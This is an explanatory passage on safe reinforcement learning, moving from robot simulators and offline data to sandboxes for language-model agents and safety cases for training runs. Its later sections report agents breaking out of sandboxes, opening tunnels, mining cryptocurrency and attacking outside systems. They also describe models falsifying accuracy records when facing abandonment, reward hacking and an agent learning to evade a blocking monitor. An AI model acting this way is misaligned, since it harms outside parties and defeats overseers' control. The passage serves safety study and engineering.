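
A mentor or overseer can protect the delivery robot only if they recognise the danger and respond in time. Designers can avoid relying on anyone's reactions by letting the agent make its mistakes where they do no damage. A robot can fall down simulated stairs repeatedly or learn from recordings of journeys made by people, and a software agent can practise on a computer isolated from all others. The agent then no longer has to avoid every failure during training, provided that what it learns also holds in the real world and that its training actions have no effect there.

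### From the simulator to the real system

A simulator is a program that calculates the result of each action. Every error inside it is recoverable, a condition that most regret guarantees require. After training, engineers copy the policy to the real machine, a step called *transfer*.

Suppose the speeding car trains in a simulator where hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. A policy that maximises reward learns to brake as late as the simulator allows, about 31 metres from the curb at 80 km/h. If the real brakes slow the car by only 7 metres per second every second, it hits the curb at about 28 km/h. An error of one eighth is enough to cause a crash because the policy leaves no spare braking distance.

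In general, if the simulator misjudges the probability of any outcome, or group of outcomes, of a single move by at most ε, then

|chance of catastrophe in reality − chance in the simulator| ≤ Tε

for a trip of T moves. With ε at 0.001 and trips of 100 moves, a robot that never falls in the simulator could still fall on up to 10% of real trips. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per trip, ε would have to be 1 in 10 million. Engineers who wanted to show by observation that a move had no unmodelled outcome with a higher probability than that would need about 30 million real repetitions without one. The bound describes the worst case, and most errors in a simulator are harmless because they concern places far from any hazard. But it does mean that a perfect simulated record is worth little without evidence about the simulator itself.

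The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training in many versions of the simulator. If the braking strength varies between 6 and 9 m/s², a policy that is safe in every version starts braking about 41 metres from the curb, which is early enough with the real brakes. On a wet road that halves the original braking strength from 8 to 4 m/s², the car still hits the curb at about 46 km/h. The designers could include icy roads, but if the braking strength could be as low as 2 m/s², the car would always have to start braking 123 metres away. Varying braking strength or friction also can't add a stairwell that the designers left out of the simulator.

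In the SOOPER experiments with a remote-controlled car, further learning on the real vehicle roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy, which gives one measure of the gap between simulation and reality. Part of that gain may have come from the starting policy being deliberately cautious rather than from errors in the simulator. Simulators therefore have a more modest use, which is to provide a cautious first policy or a first safety critic for the real task.

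### Learning from recorded data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and takes no actions until training ends. It therefore cannot cause a new failure while learning, but it could cause one when it first runs the trained policy.

Suppose a person has driven the delivery robot on 5,000 trips without a fall. The recordings include many visits to the square beside the stairwell, but the driver always went north or south from there, never east. Q-learning still needs a value for going east, because its update takes the maximum over all available actions. A neural network extrapolates one. Because the desk lies to the east, and moving towards the desk usually turns out well, the network might assign a value of 46 to the move east and 44 to the safe move north.

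A robot that was exploring would try the move, fall and correct the estimate. The offline robot can't try the move during training, so the error remains and spreads to the moves that lead there. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of one point per move, the update gives a move onto the square a value of 0.99 × 46 − 1 = 44.5 instead of 42.6, so the route to the edge looks better too. More training on the same recordings doesn't help, since none of them shows what happens when the robot goes east.

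Designers can forbid actions that the driver rarely or never took, or lower the value of each action in proportion to how little data supports it, much as the conservative critic raises its estimates of risk. Either rule would stop the robot from going east, but would also stop it from finding a safe short cut that the driver never used.

Staying close to the driver is hard because small chances of error add up over many moves. If the policy has a 1% chance per move of doing something the driver wouldn't have done, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 moves. It may then be on a square that appears nowhere in the recordings, and a careful driver will have left no examples of how to recover. Recordings of careful driving are also poor training data for a safety critic, because they contain no falls.

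Recordings also provide little evidence about how safe a new policy would be. If the policy makes ten choices on a trip, each of which the driver made only one time in ten, only about one recorded trip in ten billion would match all ten by chance. The engineers therefore have to rely on the same extrapolated values that produced the policy, or run it to find out.

### Failures that happen only in front of a judge

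The missing data could come from imagined failures. In a theoretical model from 2016, the agent's designers have a judge who can decide whether a *transcript*, a record of everything the agent observed and did, is catastrophic. The judge can also assess transcripts of episodes that never happened. During a real episode, the agent has no time to consult the judge, and a single real catastrophe counts as complete failure.

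With unlimited access to the judge, the designers could train any competent learning algorithm to avoid catastrophes. Before each real episode, they would simulate the agent in every possible environment and show the judge the transcripts. Whenever the judge found a catastrophe, the designers would add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again, so the agent would learn from the failure without anyone being hurt. The search would end once no environment could make the agent fail, which takes a limited number of rounds with a competent learner.

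There are too many possible environments to check them all. If each of 100 moves can be followed by one of two observations, there are about 10³⁰ sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment and is rewarded for provoking a catastrophe. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row. This protects the agent only if the adversary exposes the agent's weaknesses at least as well as the real world would, and the model's author did not expect the method to work on its own.

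The judge must also assess decisions, not just outcomes. Some imaginable environments end in disaster whatever the agent does, so no policy could pass if every bad outcome counted against the agent. In this model, a transcript is catastrophic only if the agent's observations were plausible and its decision was catastrophically bad given those observations. The approach therefore can't help the original delivery robot, because no judge could fault it for driving over a drop that its sensors can't detect. It could help a robot with a downward-facing camera, since the adversary could show that robot pictures of thousands of stairwells.

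A very capable agent might choose disastrous actions that look harmless to a person. The model then requires a judge more competent than the agent, such as a person working with other AI systems, and such a judge may not be available.

### Searching for rare failures

Adversarial testing can also estimate how often a trained agent fails, which random testing does slowly when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) trains a predictor on the failures of earlier, less reliable versions of the agent and uses it to choose which situations to test. The method relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as the earlier versions, only less often.

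Suppose an episode can start in a million equally likely ways and the agent fails from ten of them. The predictor produces a shortlist of 1,000 starts that includes all ten. If the engineers run half their tests from the shortlist, they find a failure about once in 200 tests instead of once in 100,000.

They have to correct for having picked hard cases. Each failure counts with the weight

(probability of that start in normal use) / (probability of that start in the tests).

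A start on the shortlist has a probability of 1 in a million in normal use and 1 in 2,000 in the tests, so its weight is 0.002. The engineers expect ten failures in 2,000 tests, which gives the correct failure rate of 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 100,000.

Uesato and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task, where it found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. It does worse when the predictor overlooks some kinds of failure. If the shortlist contained only five of the ten bad starts, the 1,000 tests outside it would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the others, and the estimate would almost always be half the true rate. The predictor could easily miss a failure that appeared only in the final agent, perhaps because that agent had learned a manoeuvre that no earlier version could perform.

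### Sandboxes for language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to operate computers. The model receives a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and writes commands. A computer runs them and returns the output, and the model writes more commands. At the end, automated tests determine the reward. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

For agents that operate computers, a *sandbox* serves the same purpose as a simulator. It is an isolated computing environment where the agent can delete files or crash programs without affecting anything else. Unlike a simulated robot, however, the agent runs real commands on a real machine, and only the sandbox's restrictions, which can have gaps, contain the effects.

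*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of an open-source coding agent called ROME, describes such a case. Their training system gave each task its own sandbox with its own network restrictions. The firewall of their cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had issued the commands responsible.

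In the most serious instance, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why it did. The team describes the acts as side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. However, a language model can also repeat commands from its earlier training text, and the records alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

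The team's specification left out a hazard, mining. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks and was not penalized for mining. Designers who had written a cost function for deleted files and crashed servers could have overlooked mining just as easily as the delivery robot's designers overlooked the stairwell. The firewall gave a danger signal only after the traffic had started.

The team then sorted the problems into three groups: harmful acts, actions outside the limits people had set, and behaviour that people could not interpret or audit. They built a system that hides temptations and attacks inside ordinary tasks, for instance by steering an agent towards editing protected system files as a quick way to finish a coding job. They produced example solutions to these tasks with no unsafe steps and used them in later training. This method resembles the adversary and judge of the theoretical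 model and has the same limit, since the training covers only the hazards that the team has seen or can think of.

### Measuring harmful acts during training

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such behaviour under controlled conditions. They trained eight fairly small language models on ordinary coding problems and rewarded them for correct code. They added one of 108 hand-written scenarios to the instructions for each problem. In a scenario, the model might read that a file records its accuracy and that the developers may abandon a model that performs poorly. The researchers used automatic checks to detect harmful code, such as commands that falsified the record, deleted another model's files, used up the computer's memory or sent data elsewhere.

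A third of the scenarios told the model outright to do something harmful, a third only hinted at it, and a third gave background information and no suggestion at all. The score is the share of training runs with at least one harmful act:

| Model | Explicit instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 86% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 49% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 37% | 29% |
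| Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning | 48% | 16% | 3% |

With background information only, the other seven models scored between 3% and 29%, far below Llama's 74%. The score also rises with the length of the run, so 74% doesn't mean that the model behaved badly most of the time. If a run consisted of 1,000 independent attempts, a 0.14% chance of a harmful act in each would be enough to produce that score.

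The models that reasoned step by step scored lower because they concentrated on the coding problem and tended to ignore the surrounding instructions. But in another test, the researchers put the same background text in a file next to the coding problem and let two reasoning models find it by exploring the folder. One model's score rose from 3% to 84%, and the other's from 6% to 69%. The file's name marked it as important, so the test shows what an agent may do with such information but doesn't measure how often it would come across any.

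In a scenario with instructions to leak data, harmful outputs quickly became rarer during training when the reward depended only on solving the problem, although they never stopped. The model had mostly been writing code that did the harm but didn't solve the problem, so it received little reward. When the reward also depended on following the instructions, harmful outputs became more common. A task reward therefore discourages harm only as long as doing the harm keeps the model from solving the problem, and a more capable model could write a program that does the harm and solves the problem.

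Teaching the models before the run to refuse harmful requests helped the two Qwen models tested but hardly changed Llama's score. Plaut found that safety training can survive later training. It still has to cover the relevant situations.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why a sandbox only partly solves the problem. An agent can disrupt training from inside the sandbox by filling the disk or exhausting the memory. Some sandboxes allow network access by default, and developers may loosen restrictions because the agent needs tools. Several open-source training programs use no sandbox. The researchers expect such problems to be sporadic under current practice, since they depend on particular background information or a particular environment. The team only had enough computing power to test small models, so the study doesn't measure the risk in the largest ones.

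### Incidents in evaluations and in training

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in evaluations. In July, OpenAI models gained internet access during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by an outside party. The company had reported these cases on 30 July.

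If a harmful act earns a reward during training, the next update makes the agent more likely to repeat it. An escape from the sandbox during training can therefore do damage outside and also teach the agent to escape. An escape during an evaluation doesn't teach the agent anything, because evaluations don't update the policy.

The evaluation incidents nevertheless slowed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, some work on Astra already met the stricter security standards, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to safer environments.

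Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot, although the run should have had no internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training systems. They found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and the company repaired them. Reinforcement learning resumed without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

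OpenAI said the search had found no way out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, but like the adversary's failure to win a game, its strength depends on how good the searching agents were. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this.

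After the evaluation incidents, Anthropic paused the higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It did not report an escape from its own training runs. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer version of the classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, judged this pause more important than the company's shorter halt to cyber evaluations, and plausibly much more expensive.

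### Faulty environments as a cause

Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies also blamed the goals the agent had learned from its training environments. An environment here is a task together with the program that scores it. If the scoring has a loophole, the agent may learn *reward hacking*, collecting the reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by cheating on a test instead of solving the problem.

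Anthropic had found signs of this months before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and went back to a copy saved before the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned none. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for loopholes, broken tasks or configuration errors, and returned them to use only after repairs. Some faulty environments had stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

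To test how such environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments with known loopholes. It then placed the model in simulations of the summer's incidents, where another language model made up the result of every command, so no real systems were at risk. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to others. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly.

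The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that training on loopholes can cause this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because faulty environments normally make up a small part of training and the experiment used a higher proportion of them. Anthropic treats cheating in training as one of several causes.

### Safety cases for training runs

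*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the pause, applies the idea before deployment, to safety during learning. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

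The accompanying guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover three areas:

- **Alignment**, or training the model to act as its developers intend. Developers should remove loopholes from the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** Saved versions of the model should attack the sandbox and every service it could touch, so that engineers can close the gaps.
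- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically, while tamper-proof records preserve what the agents did.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Training adds another problem because the policy, unlike an aircraft, keeps changing after it is reviewed. Any argument for continuing a training run must either cover future versions of the policy or rely on containment and monitoring that would work however the agent changes.

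OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models, and that frontier training should have no live internet access for now.

### What carries over to open-ended computer use

Several ideas from safe reinforcement learning appear in these measures under other names. Anthropic's classifier for evaluations checks each command and blocks suspicious ones before they run, as a shield does. It is most like the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on human vetoes. The Road Runner agent learned to get around an early Blocker, and Anthropic changed the version of its classifier for training environments so that it would not give the model a reason to learn to evade it.

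The backup policy also works for software agents, in one respect better than for robots, because a software agent can usually stop at any moment without harm, whereas a car may brake too late. The delay before the agent stops still matters. Fortune describes an OpenAI tool that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the agent if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 180 more in half an hour.

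Resets can reverse only some of an agent's effects. Anthropic could undo three days of learning by loading an older copy of the model, and a sandbox can restore deleted files from a saved image, but neither method can retrieve leaked data or repair another company's server.

The methods with the strongest guarantees apply least well to agents that run commands on a computer. A constrained Markov decision process needs a cost signal, and nobody has a function that measures how harmful an arbitrary command is. Whether deleting a folder is harmless depends on what it contains, who owns it and whether a copy exists. Designers can attach costs to particular events, such as contact with a forbidden address, but the limit then covers only those events. A shield computed in advance needs a model that includes every possible outcome of every action. Such a model is feasible for eight squares and a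 ramp, but not for a computer on which the agent can write new programs.

Expanding a safe set fails for a related reason. It assumes that neighbouring states are about equally dangerous, but a command that clears a temporary folder can differ by only a few characters from one that erases a whole disk. Algorithms that decide when to ask a mentor by measuring distance from earlier situations make a similar assumption, and they would also need a great deal of the mentor's time. ROME's training drew on more than a million recorded task attempts, and a person who spent one minute on each would need almost two years without a break.

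Unlike simulated robots, language models can also reason about whether their surroundings are real, which makes training them safely harder. Anthropic's preliminary analysis of its evaluation incidents suggests that the models, which had been told the systems around them were simulated, may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. An agent that has learned to treat every environment as practice may act recklessly in a real one. If an agent can tell the difference, it may behave well only in tests, so its test results would be weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

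Cutting off the internet isolates the agent much more strongly during training, but it also makes training less like real use. The agent may practise on copies of websites and services, but it first encounters the real ones when people start to use it. OpenAI says that at that stage it relies less on sandboxing and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.
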